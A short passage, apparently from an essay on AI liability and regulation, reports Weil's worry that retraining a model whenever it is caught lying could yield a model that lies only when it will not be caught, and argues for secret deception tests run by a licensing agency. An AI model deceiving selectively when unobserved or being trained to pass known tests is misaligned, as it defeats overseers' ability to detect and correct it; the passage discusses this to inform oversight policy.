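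Weil worries that developers might prevent small accidents without removing the underlying danger. A developer that retrained its model each time it caught the model lying might end up with a model that lied only when it wouldn't be caught. Claims would fall and insurers would lower the premium, although the risk of catastrophe had not changed. A licensing agency would therefore need to run its own tests for deception and keep them secret, so that the developer couldn't train the model to pass them.
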